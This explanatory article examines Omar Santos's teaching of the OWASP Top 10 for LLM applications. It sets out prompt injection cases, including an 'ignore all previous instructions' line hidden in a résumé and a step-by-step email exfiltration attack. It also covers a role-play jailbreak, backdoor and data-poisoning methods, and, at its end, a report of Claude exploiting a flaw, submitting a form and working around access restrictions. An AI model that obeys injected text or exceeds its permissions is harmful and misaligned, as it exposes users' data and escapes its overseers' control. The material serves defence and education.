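# Omar Santos and the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications

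## What is the OWASP list, and what part has Omar Santos had in it?

The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications is a free guide to the main security risks in software that uses large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write replies to prompts. Volunteers working under the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published the list in 2023 and have since replaced it with a 2025 edition and then a 2026 edition. Omar Santos, a Distinguished Engineer at the networking company Cisco, has taught the list in a book and two video courses. OWASP's website has a page under his name, but it describes no work on the list, and OWASP credits other people with starting and leading the list.

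### OWASP and its Top 10 lists

OWASP is a community that publishes free articles, methods, documentation and tools on software security. The OWASP Foundation, a US nonprofit dating from 2004, supports its projects (OWASP, 2024). The original OWASP Top 10 covers web applications. Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, wrote it when most developers had little idea how to build a secure website. Steve Wilson, who started the LLM list, dates Williams's list to 2001 in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of an O'Reilly book on LLM security, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* dates it to 2003.

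A Top 10 shows developers with limited time which weaknesses to check first, and gives security staff common names for the attacks their products are likely to face. Each entry in the LLM list describes a risk, gives examples and attack scenarios, and recommends ways to prevent or limit the damage. Under "overreliance", for instance, OWASP (2023) describes a model that recommends a code library that does not exist. A developer trusts the suggestion and unknowingly builds a malicious package into the company's software. OWASP advises checking the model's suggestions against trusted sources, especially when they involve other people's code.

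Many of these weaknesses resemble ones in the older web list. The LLM list focuses on how they change when an application contains a language model, and on how developers must adapt the usual remedies.

### Origin and editions

In the spring of 2023 Wilson was looking for research on vulnerabilities specific to LLMs, but found little organised work on them, although there was plenty on AI security in general. Wilson used ChatGPT to summarise the available papers and blog posts, then gave it a few entries from the web list and asked it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in a similar format. Wilson sent the draft to Williams, who had written the original web list, to find out whether the idea seemed novel. Williams was then chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which OWASP lists as Wilson's employer in its roll of the version 1.0 core team. Williams was encouraging, but Wilson had not mentioned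 that ChatGPT wrote most of the draft.

The published list owes more to a working group than to that draft. Members brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 distinct threats, then cut them to ten over several rounds of voting. Smaller teams refined each entry and put it out for public review. In version 1.1, dated 16 October 2023, OWASP put the size of the group at nearly 500 experts, with over 125 active contributors. Ads Dawson of the AI company Cohere led that update, which came about two months after version 1.0. According to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023), it dealt with 35 suggestions from the community and drew clearer lines between related risks. The ten categories of the 2023 edition are these:

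| No. | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | Insecure output handling | The application passes the model's output to other software without checking it |
| 3 | Training data poisoning | Someone tampers with training data to change how the model behaves |
| 4 | Model denial of service | An attacker triggers resource-heavy operations that slow the service or run up its costs |
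| 5 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Weaknesses enter through outside datasets, models or plugins |
| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals confidential data in its responses |
| 7 | Insecure plugin design | Plugins accept unsafe input or lack proper access control |
| 8 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 9 | Overreliance | People or systems trust the model's output without oversight |
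| 10 | Model theft | Someone copies or extracts a proprietary model |

OWASP announced the 2025 edition on 19 November 2024, with Wilson as project lead and Scott Clinton as co-lead. The new edition widened "model denial of service" into "unbounded consumption" to include unexpected costs. It added an entry on vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations of text that many applications search to find documents for the model to answer from (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Another new entry covers leaks of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The edition also renamed "insecure output handling" to "improper output handling" and "training data poisoning" to "data and model poisoning".

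By then the list was part of a larger programme. In April 2025 IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond 'Top 10'* reported that the newly named OWASP GenAI Security Project had over 600 contributing experts from more than 18 countries. Clinton co-founded the project and runs its strategy and operations, according to OWASP's profile *Scott Clinton*. In December 2025 the project published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, in which a model plans and acts through software tools.

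The 2026 edition of the LLM list followed on 3 August according to OWASP (2026), or 4 August according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names Wilson and Rock Lambros as its project leads. In a September press release, OWASP (2026) described Clinton as chair and co-founder of the wider project, and Wilson as founder of the list and a board member. The same release puts the project's membership above 30,000, but that figure counts LinkedIn members, so it measures interest rather than how many people write the guidance.

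### Omar Santos's career

Santos came to AI security from vulnerability disclosure, which means telling customers and other companies about flaws in products so that they can fix them. Duke University's short biography *Omar Santos*, written for its programme for security executives, says he has worked at Cisco for more than 25 years and directs research there on AI security and vulnerabilities. He served in the US Marine Corps before joining Cisco.

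Much of Santos's public work has been on technical standards. He chairs the committee behind the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format for security advisories that software can read, and his work on it led to an ISO standard. He also helped establish the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, which lets a supplier state whether a known flaw affects a particular product, and founded OpenEoX, an effort to standardise how suppliers announce that they will stop supporting a product. According to Cisco's biography of him, he also sits on the board of OASIS Open, the standards organisation that hosts CSAF, and co-chairs a group for product security teams at the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. He led the Red Team Village at the hacker conference DEF CON for several years. Cisco also credits him with over 25 books, 21 video courses and over 50 research papers.

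Santos's main institutional post in AI security is co-chair of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, separate from OWASP, that helps organisations build and run AI systems securely. Cisco donated Project CodeGuard, its open-source project for making AI-generated code more secure, to CoSAI, and Santos announced the donation. CoSAI and OWASP work on related problems and share some people, so it is easy to credit Santos's CoSAI work to OWASP by mistake.

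### Evidence of a role in OWASP

The best evidence that Santos has some connection with the list is a page on the GenAI Security Project's website, OWASP's *Omar Santos* (2025). Its text consists only of his name, a project editor's byline and the date 6 June 2025. The links to the previous and next pages lead to Santosh Kumar and Vinay Vishwanatha, who both contributed to version 1.1. This suggests that the page belongs to a series on contributors, and OWASP presumably had some reason to include Santos. The page does not show what he contributed, when, or to which publication.

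Omar Santos does not appear in the contributor list of version 1.1. Cisco's representative there is Santosh Kumar, whose first name could mislead someone searching for "Santos". Omar Santos is also not among the core team that OWASP credits with key roles in version 1.0. These absences are good evidence that he had no leading part in the 2023 edition, but they do not rule out a smaller one, because version 1.1 lists fewer than a hundred names while OWASP counts over 125 active contributors.

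There is less evidence about the next two editions, and no document found gives Santos a role in either. OWASP's announcement of the 2025 edition quotes Wilson, Clinton and a number of sponsors. The 2026 press release quotes the same two leaders and executives from security companies. Neither mentions Santos, but a press release would not normally name a reviewer or someone who wrote a few paragraphs. It is more certain that he led neither edition, because OWASP and the trade press name the leaders and he is not one of them.

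The project's work on agents fits the same pattern. In December 2025 Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced themselves as the leaders of that work and named an expert review board. The board includes Hyrum Anderson of Cisco and Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services, whom they describe as a CoSAI leader. Santos is affiliated with both Cisco and CoSAI, but other people represented them on the board. The three leaders refer readers to the published document for the full acknowledgements, so Santos could still have made a smaller contribution. A companion guide from OWASP, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, lists all its contributors and reviewers, and he is not among them. The guide lists Cisco as a corporate supporter, one of about a hundred organisations that lend resources and expertise, but this doesn't show which employees did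 the work.

The OWASP project's newsletter names Dmitry Raidman and Helen Oakley as leaders of its work on the AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, data and software that make up an AI system. OWASP's *AIBOM Generator Initiative* lists Sonu Kumar and Jason Ross. Santos would have been a natural contributor, since his own book has a section on the subject, but OWASP's *Core Team Member* page, which profiles Raidman, Oakley and Ross among others, has no entry for him.

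Santos's biographies also suggest that he has not led any part of the project. Neither Cisco's nor Duke's mentions OWASP, although both describe committees and special interest groups in detail. People who have held posts in the project tend to advertise them. John Sotiropoulos, for example, opens the slides of *Agentic Security* (2026) with his founding co-lead role on the LLM list and his seat on the project's board. If Santos had held a leading role, his biographies would very likely include it. They are much weaker evidence about minor contributions, which a biography covering such a long career would leave out anyway. These documents support saying that OWASP lists Santos on its project site, but not that he is an author, leader or founder of the Top 10.

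### The list in Santos's teaching

Santos's use of the list in teaching is much better documented. One example is *Beyond the Algorithm* (2024), a book on AI security, privacy and ethics that he wrote with Petar Radanliev. Chapter 4 has a section on the "OWASP Top Ten for LLMs", followed by a heading for each of the ten 2023 categories, in OWASP's order.

According to the preface, the chapter "covers but goes beyond the OWASP top ten for LLMs", and the table of contents confirms this. The chapter also covers attacks that apply to machine learning generally, not just to language models. These include membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, and evasion, in which small changes to an input cause errors in a model's output. Another is model inversion, which uses a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data.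 None of these has its own category in the 2023 list, which OWASP wrote for people building applications with language models.

In March 2024 the same two authors released a video course of nearly five hours, *AI Security and Responsible AI Practices* (2024). Its third lesson includes a section on the OWASP list. Santos then made the list the backbone of a course he taught alone, *Securing Generative AI* (2025), which came out in November 2024 with a 2025 copyright date. The course runs for three and a half hours over six lessons, and Lessons 2 to 5 go through all ten of the 2023 categories in order:

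- Lesson 2 covers prompt injection and insecure output handling.
- Lesson 3 covers training data poisoning, model denial of service and the supply chain, with extra material on open-source models and cloud services.
- Lesson 4 covers sensitive information disclosure, insecure plugin design and excessive agency.
- Lesson 5 covers overreliance and model theft, then turns to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.

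Several section titles in Lesson 2 also closely repeat the wording of recommendations in version 1.1, including its advice to control a model's access to backend systems and to label the source of each piece of prompt text. Santos was evidently teaching from OWASP's document itself. This doesn't show that he helped write it, since the document is free for anyone to use.

Before discussing the individual risks, Santos presents the list alongside two other references. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, arranged by stage from reconnaissance to the final damage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that defines terms for attacks and defences. A developer can take a weakness from the OWASP list, look up in ATLAS how an attacker might reach it, and describe both in NIST's terms. *Beyond the Algorithm*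 makes a similar pairing and devotes most of Chapter 5 to ATLAS.

*Securing Generative AI* came out in November 2024, the same month OWASP replaced the edition of the list that the course uses. The course therefore teaches "insecure output handling" and "training data poisoning" as current categories, though OWASP had just renamed both. It probably uses the older list because video courses take time to record and edit, not by choice. It still covers the subject of one of the new edition's two additions, since Lesson 6, on RAG, includes sections on securing embedding models and vector databases. The other addition, system prompt leakage, has no section of its own.

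## How does Santos explain prompt injection and insecure output handling?

Lesson 2 of *Securing Generative AI* covers two risks that many attacks combine. Hostile input steers the model (prompt injection), and an application then acts on the reply without checking it properly (insecure output handling). Santos defines prompt injection, shows real attacks and spends three sections on ways to limit them, then discusses unsafe output and how to check it.

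His book with Petar Radanliev spends much less space on output handling. Pearson's published table of contents shows prompt injection starting on page 113, and both insecure output handling and the next category starting on page 115, so the book covers insecure output handling in less than a page.

A diagram in the book connects the two risks by showing the trust boundaries in an LLM application. These are the points where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, so the receiving part has to check it. Santos and Radanliev mark two boundaries in a system with a person, outside sources of prompt text, the application, the model, internal data and server-side functions. Inputs and prompts can carry an attack to the model, and the damage can then spread through the model's responses and any reading or writing of data that follows.

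### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

An application usually sends a language model one long piece of text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and perhaps a web page or email for the model to work on. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from everything before it.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing in this process separates instructions from data. A sentence in an email can affect the model's output in the same way as a sentence from the developer. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, but this only reduces the chance that it will follow an attacker's.

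In version 1.1 of its list, OWASP concluded in 2023 that no foolproof prevention exists within the model, and recommended measures that limit the impact of an attack. Newer models have not changed this. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (August 2026) describes the same structural weakness.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types hostile instructions into the application. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who tells a support chatbot to forget its previous instructions, query private data stores and exploit weaknesses in the function that sends email. This lets the attacker run code on the company's systems.

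In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read later. Giannis Tziakouris and Yuri Kramarz of Talos, Cisco's security research group, describe a job applicant who, in late 2024, added a line to a résumé telling the reader to ignore all previous instructions and recommend the candidate. The text was white on a near-white background, so human reviewers could not see it, but the AI screening tool read it and followed the instructions.

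The attacker in such a case needs no access to the application, because the user provides that access. Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy" because an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate powers. For example, an assistant that can read an employee's files may use that access on behalf of whoever wrote the document it is processing.

Tziakouris and Kramarz consider indirect injection harder to defend against for several reasons. Any source the model can read may carry an attack, and filters on the user's prompts don't check text that arrives through document retrieval. Attackers can also hide instructions in images or in the comments of a web page, where a human reviewer is unlikely to notice them.

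In a December 2023 post for Cisco, Santos also named prompt injection as one way to achieve "initial access", the stage of an attack at which an intruder first gets into a system. How far the intruder gets after that depends largely on what the application does with the model's output.

### How output becomes an attack

Attackers can influence a model's output through the prompt, so OWASP compares insecure output handling to giving users indirect access to additional functions. Unlike overreliance, it can do damage even if nobody reads the output.

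The kind of damage depends on the program that receives the text:

- A web browser runs any JavaScript in a page. If the application inserts the model's reply into the page unchanged, a script in the reply runs as though it belonged to the site. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), and it can let an attacker read the victim's data or act in the victim's account.
- A database carries out commands in a language called SQL. OWASP describes a chat feature that turns users' requests into SQL. A user asks for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it.
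- A shell runs operating-system commands. If the application sends the model's text straight to a shell, an attacker can run commands on the server.

Auto-GPT, an early program for autonomous AI agents, had a flaw in how it ran code. According to Coralogix, instructions on an attacker's website led the agent to misuse its function for running Python code and escape the container that isolated it from the rest of the machine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

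Web developers already have remedies for these weaknesses, and the right one depends on where the text is sent. tianpan.co's *Output As Payload* (2026) recommends encoding text for a web page so the browser displays a script instead of running it. For a database, it recommends parameterised queries, in which the developer fixes the command in advance and the database treats anything added later as a plain value. For a shell, it recommends an allowlist, which permits only approved commands.

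Parameterised queries work when the model supplies only a value, such as a customer's name, as a user does in an ordinary web form. They don't help in OWASP's example, where the model writes the whole command, because a command to delete every table is valid SQL. That application has to reject destructive commands or connect through a database account that cannot delete anything.

Some unsafe output causes trouble only later. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives the example of a software company that uses a model to write code. The code may contain an SQL injection flaw that ships with the product, so OWASP recommends thorough code review.

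### Santos's four defences

Santos starts with ChatML, a format that labels each piece of text as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, or the assistant (the model's own earlier replies). The labels help the model determine whose instructions should take priority. In *AI and LLM Cyber Risks and Mitigation*, a live class with a nearly identical segment on these two risks, Santos presents ChatML as a way to reduce the risk of indirect injection.

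That claim is reasonable, but the three labels fit indirect injection poorly. An email from a stranger doesn't come from the developer, the user or the model. If the application pastes the email into the user's message, ChatML labels the attacker's words as the user's. The developer therefore also has to mark the outside text within the message. In the live class, Santos teaches students to separate untrusted content and label it as untrusted.

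Next he limits the model's access to back-end systems (the databases, mail servers and other services behind the application). OWASP advises applying least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task requires. This defence works even when the model fails to detect an attack. For example, a malicious email can't make an assistant fetch payroll records that it has no access to.

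The same rule applies to API tokens, the credentials a program presents to use individual services. Anyone who can steer the model can use the tokens it holds, so OWASP recommends giving the model its own tokens and restricting what each one permits. A token for a mail service might, for example, allow the assistant to read messages but not send or delete them. In *Securing the LLM Stack*, a March 2024 post for Cisco, Santos added that developers should store tokens securely and never write them into the application's code.

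The lesson ends with OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a catalogue of security requirements for testing web applications. The part that OWASP cites for this risk covers validation, which rejects text that does not have the expected form, sanitisation, which removes dangerous parts, and encoding, which makes the rest safe to display. OWASP advises treating the model like any other user and applying these checks to its responses. Santos's choice of a general web standard fits his 2024 post, in which he calls for traditional web security practices in the parts of AI applications that users see.

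His live class covers one more safeguard, asking the user to approve critical actions. This helps only when the user can spot the problem. Tziakouris and Kramarz illustrate this in a fictional case study for Cisco, in which an employee reviews an email drafted by an AI assistant and agrees to send it. The attached PDF contains instructions that the employee cannot see, and they take effect when the recipients ask their own assistants to summarise it.

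### An example: the email that leaks private data

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mailbox, and the mail program displays the assistant's replies with any images they contain. An attack could then go as follows:

1. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions to find a confidential message and copy it into an image link.
2. The user asks for a summary of new mail, and the application adds the attacker's email to the prompt.
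3. The model follows the hidden instructions and retrieves the confidential message.
4. The model writes a summary containing a link to an image on the attacker's server. The web address in the link includes the confidential text.
5. The mail program loads the image automatically. To do so it sends the full address to the attacker's server, which records it.

Santos's defences act at different points in this sequence:

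| Defence | Where it acts | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|
| ChatML and other source labels | The model reads the hidden instructions | The model is less likely to follow them |
| Limited back-end access | The model retrieves the confidential message | Stops the attack if the assistant can open only the email it is summarising |
| Scoped API tokens | The model calls the mail service | A token restricted to that email stops the attack; a read-only token for the whole mailbox does not |
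| Output checks based on ASVS | The application passes on the reply | Stops the leak if the application removes links to unapproved addresses |

Giving the assistant a read-only token doesn't stop the data from leaking, because the mail program makes the request that carries the data out, without asking the user to approve anything. An output check that looks only for scripts can also fail, since an image link contains no code. The application has to check where the link leads.

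According to a chapter on AI security published by Manning, such systems are most dangerous when they combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. Removing any one of these defeats the worst attacks. In this example, the outside channel is the image, so the mail program could close it by not loading images from unknown servers.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, which received a public identifier in 2025. Coralogix reports that a crafted email made Copilot put sensitive data into a web address, and that the surrounding software, not the model, carried out the harmful action. The flaw has since received a public advisory and a fix, and lecture slides from UT Austin use it as evidence that the threat is real.

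### Is jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection?

The book's example of prompt injection is quite different from the email attack. Under the caption "Prompt Injection Example", Santos and Radanliev print a role-play prompt in which the user asks the model to play an amoral character who never refuses a request. The user is trying to get the model to write material it would normally refuse to write, which is usually called jailbreaking. The prompt involves no outside document or private data.

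Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety training of the model itself. By that definition, the book's example is a jailbreak, not a prompt injection. David C's definition is similar to Willison's because it also depends on a developer combining instructions with untrusted content.

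OWASP uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly. In 2023 it treated "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, so the book's caption matches the edition Santos and Radanliev were working from. In its 2025 text, OWASP instead treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, in which the attacker gets the model to disregard its safety rules entirely. The list's founder also uses the term broadly in *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* (Wilson, 2024), where he counts the abuse of Tay, an early chatbot, as the first high-profile case of prompt injection.

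Willison's usage is more helpful for choosing defences, though either is defensible. Santos's four measures would do little against the role-play prompt, because ChatML would correctly label it as the user's text, the attack needs no back-end access or tokens, and the harmful reply may be ordinary prose that passes every ASVS check. A developer who tests an application only with role-play prompts could also miss the email attack. In Talos's fictional case, the company's guardrails catch obvious jailbreaks but let a poisoned document through.

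### How far source labels help

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection because both attacks turn data into instructions. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a badly written application runs it. But David C considers the comparison dangerous, because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar cure.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database itself enforces the separation between instructions and data. ChatML labels are just more text that the model takes into account when it predicts the next token, so an attacker's text can still outweigh them. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking data as separate from instructions made injection harder, and says that even simple tags around outside content can help. But these methods add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make.

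The Talos post for Cisco reaches the same view. It recommends marking outside text with tags, and says they work better with models trained to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above retrieved content. It calls all of these defences "probabilistic" and reports that researchers regularly find ways around new guardrails within weeks. Tags are therefore worth using, since they take little effort and stop some attacks, but developers should not rely on them to protect private data.

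Santos teaches ChatML, the least dependable of the defences he covers, before access limits. OWASP's 2023 advice begins with access limits and mentions ChatML third. Santos's order is a little awkward because a student who remembers only the first defence will miss the stronger ones, although his course does include them and the order is not necessarily a ranking.

The comparison with SQL injection fits insecure output handling better than prompt injection. Once a model's reply reaches a database or browser, that software can enforce a boundary, and the established remedies apply. David C also emphasizes safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. One rule in the post is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the rest of the mailbox. David C suggests that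 an application may not be a good use for a language model if it cannot work under such limits and its owner cannot accept the remaining risk.

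## How does Santos explain training data poisoning and excessive agency?

Training data poisoning corrupts a model during training. Excessive agency causes harm after training, when the model acts through other software with more power than its task needs. Santos explains poisoning most fully in Chapter 4 of his book with Radanliev, in a separate section before the OWASP list. His 2024 course has one section on excessive agency, but he has written much more about AI agents since.

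### How poisoned data changes a model

A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit its training data. If an attacker adds or alters examples in that data, the model learns from those too. Santos and Radanliev draw this as a chain in which poisoned data enters the training data, the developer trains the model as usual, and the model then produces erroneous outputs.

Data poisoning attacks can be indiscriminate or targeted. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse overall. For example, an attacker who mislabels thousands of messages in a spam filter's training data makes the filter worse at sorting everyone's mail. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour only for specific inputs, so the same filter might work well except that it lets through mail from one sender. This is harder to notice because the filter's average accuracy hardly changes.

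A backdoor is a targeted attack that the attacker can switch on at will. The book divides it into four steps:

1. The attacker adds a small amount of data containing a trigger, such as an unusual pattern, along with the output the attacker wants.
2. The developer trains the model, which learns to associate the trigger with that output.
3. The developer deploys the model. It behaves as expected on most inputs, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong.
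4. The attacker puts the trigger in an input and gets the chosen output.

In the first step of the book's account, the attacker labels the data, as in the spam example. Text for training a language model usually has no labels, but the attack works in much the same way. The model learns to predict what comes next, so the attacker writes documents in which the trigger is followed by the output the attacker wants.

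Santos and Radanliev also describe a backdoor that needs no poisoned data. The attacker inserts code into the model file, and the code detects the trigger and bypasses the model. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this code, so a developer who downloads a model also needs to check where the file came from.

OWASP's 2023 edition names two ways to poison training data taken from the web. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes a page after a dataset's compilers have listed its address, for example by buying an expired domain, so later downloads contain different content. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, leaving moderators no time to undo the edit. An application that trains on its users' conversations is even easier to poison, because any user can contribute.

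### Defences for a model trained on web text

The book lists four defences against poisoning: data sanitisation and validation, anomaly detection, secure multiparty computation, and federated learning. Only the first two fit a language model trained on web text.

Sanitisation removes unwanted material before training, and validation checks that the data is as expected. Developers of large models already filter web pages for spam and duplicates, so they can add checks for poisoning to the same process. OWASP also advises them to verify where outside data comes from and record it in a machine learning bill of materials.

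Anomaly detection flags examples that differ statistically from the rest. It works best on a small, uniform dataset, such as a few thousand support conversations a company collected for fine-tuning (further training for a particular job). The web contains so much strange but harmless text that a detector would raise many false alarms there, and it could also miss a fluent article full of false statements.

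Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations compute a result together without showing one another their data. Two hospitals could use it to train a model on both sets of patient records. It keeps the records secret but does not check whether they have been falsified. Its secrecy has no benefit for web text, which is already public.

Federated learning is a more plausible defence, and OWASP also recommends it. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. A coordinator can then limit how much any one participant affects the result. However, the coordinator can't see the underlying data, which makes poisoned examples harder to find. Federated learning is also of little use when a developer has gathered all the web text in one place, because there are no separate participants to limit.

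The list makes more sense as advice on machine learning in general, which is the chapter's subject. A reader building a language model should not give all four defences equal weight.

The book has a separate list for backdoors. It repeats data sanitisation and adds three measures that involve the model itself:

- Model interpretability means studying how a model reaches its outputs, which may reveal an unexpected response to a trigger.
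- Adversarial training exposes the model to hostile inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly.
- Anomaly detection in the model's predictions looks for unusual behaviour, including after deployment.

These can help when poisoned data gets past the filters. All are difficult because the developer doesn't know the trigger, and a model with a backdoor can pass thousands of tests that don't include it.

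### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how much poisoned data an attacker needs to create a backdoor. A common assumption was that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, and so would need more poisoned documents for larger models, which train on more text.

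The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They then gave the trained models ordinary text with and without the trigger and measured how random the replies were.

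The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at all four model sizes. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, 20 for each of its 13 billion parameters, so its poisoned share was about 0.00016%, more than 20 times smaller.

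This makes filtering both more important and harder. If an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents, a filter that catches 99% of them still lets 250 through. Developers therefore also need to test the trained model, as the book's backdoor list suggests. The documents in this experiment would probably be easy to filter out, since half a page of random tokens looks nothing like normal writing, but documents that teach a model behaviour more useful to an attacker might read like ordinary web pages.

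The study's main limitation is that its backdoor only made the models output gibberish. That could disrupt a service, but it would not steal data or insert a flaw into a program. The researchers left open whether a similar number of documents could teach more complex behaviour, and whether the pattern holds for much larger models. They also put the documents into the training set themselves, while an attacker would have to find a way to get them in.

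### The three causes of excessive agency

Santos's four-step backdoor ends with the model producing an output. How much harm the backdoor does depends on what that output can trigger, which is the concern of excessive agency. Santos covers this risk in the "Avoiding Excessive Agency" section of Lesson 4 of his course. The topic follows naturally from his section on insecure plugin design, since plugins let a model act in other systems.

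The book's table of defences covers only attacks on models and has no entry for excessive agency, which is a weakness that developers create when they connect a model to other software. OWASP counts it as a vulnerability regardless of why the model goes wrong. Prompt injection is the usual trigger, but an invented fact or an ambiguous request can also lead to a harmful action.

OWASP gives three causes:

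- **Excessive functionality:** The model has tools that can do more than the task requires. For example, a developer wants an agent to read documents but installs a plugin that can also change and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions:** The tools have too much access to other systems. A plugin that only needs to read a database might connect through an account that can also alter its records.
- **Excessive autonomy:** The system carries out high-impact actions without anyone confirming them, such as deleting a user's files as soon as the model asks.

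Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse. Functionality determines which actions the model can request, and the other system carries out only the requests that permissions allow.

### An example: the support agent that can issue refunds

Suppose an online shop wants a support agent that looks up orders. The developer installs a ready-made plugin that can also issue refunds. The plugin connects through a staff account with access to every customer's orders, and refunds go through immediately.

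A dishonest customer could manipulate this agent into refunding goods that arrived safely, or into revealing another customer's address. Even without an attacker, the agent could refund the wrong order if an honest customer with two recent orders asked about "the last one."

The table shows what happens if the developer removes one cause and leaves the other two in place:

| Cause removed | Change | Damage prevented | Damage still possible |
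|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The plugin can only look up orders | All refunds by the agent | The agent can reveal other customers' orders |
| Excessive permissions | The account can only read the signed-in customer's orders | All refunds, and access to other customers' orders | The agent can try to issue a refund and wrongly tell the customer that it succeeded |
| Excessive autonomy | An employee approves each refund | Refunds that the employee recognises as wrong | The employee can believe a false claim, and the agent can reveal other customers' orders |

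Limiting permissions works best here, but only because the new account is restricted to one customer. A read-only account for the whole shop would prevent refunds but still expose everyone's orders. OWASP therefore recommends giving an agent that acts for a user only that user's access, and authorizing its actions in the other system rather than in the model.

OWASP's own example is a mailbox assistant that needs to read email but can also send it, which lets an attacker use it to send spam. Removing any one of the three causes prevents this. The developer can choose a plugin without a send function, give it read-only access, or make the user press "send". User approval is less dependable in the shop because the customer may be the attacker, whereas a mailbox owner wants to stop spam going out in their name. An employee therefore has to give the approval in the shop.

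With all three causes removed, the agent can read only the customer's own orders. It may still give someone the wrong delivery date, but it cannot spend the shop's money.

If the shop later decided that the agent should issue refunds after all, the refund function would become part of its task, and the developer would need tighter limits on its use. The payment system could accept refunds only for the signed-in customer's orders, and only up to £50 each. If it also allowed no more than ten refunds an hour across the whole shop, the shop could lose at most £500 an hour. OWASP recommends such rate limits, along with logging, to reduce damage, but does not count them as prevention.

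### Santos's later statements on agents

Santos has since said more about the environment in which agents run, meaning the accounts, tools and software that determine what they can reach. His podcast interview with UX Magazine, *Siloed Security?*, is early but weak evidence of this. The show's description of the episode, which is not a quotation from Santos, describes a future in which developers build security into complete "agent runtime environments", people supervise agents constantly, and simulations help them avoid risky actions. The episode's sponsor sells a product it calls an AI Agent Runtime Environment, which may have influenced the wording.

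His posts for Cisco are better evidence. In *Building Trust in AI Agent Ecosystems*, published in January 2026, Santos argued that once agents can change systems or run code, security has to cover more than the model's accuracy. He described trust as a property of the whole system, including identity, permissions, tools, memory, monitoring and "runtime containment". He also recommended OWASP's separate list for agentic applications as a baseline and singled out its principle of "least agency", which limits an agent's freedom to act the way least privilege limits its access.

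The post gives advice on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI applications to tools and data. It says companies should give each connection narrow permissions, isolate high-risk tools, and record what agents do with them. They should also treat whatever a tool returns as untrusted and check it before it influences a decision. In the shop example, tool output would include the text of an order note, which a customer may have written.

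Santos went further in May 2026 when he introduced the Foundry Security Spec, a published design for systems of AI agents that look for security flaws in software. Cisco expects any model to misbehave eventually, so the design's safeguards "constrain it at the substrate, not the prompt", according to the company's *Announcing Foundry Security Spec*. The substrate is the software and infrastructure around the model. For example, developers could run a model under an account that cannot issue refunds instead of relying on a prompt that tells it not to. The design has eleven principles that its users are not supposed to weaken, and Cisco traces each one to a failure in its own production systems.

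So Santos's emphasis has gradually moved from the model towards its environment. His 2024 course already taught developers to limit back-end access and API tokens. His subject has changed too, and a book largely about attacks on models naturally covers permissions less than a post about agents does. He still works on the model's behaviour. Project CodeGuard, which Foundry uses as a source of detection rules, gives coding agents security rules to follow as they write code. Both posts promote Cisco's tools, but their advice on permissions and isolation matches what OWASP recommended in 2023.

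### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

A recent case shows why the environment matters even when nobody is attacking the model. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that its model Claude had taken:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
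- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
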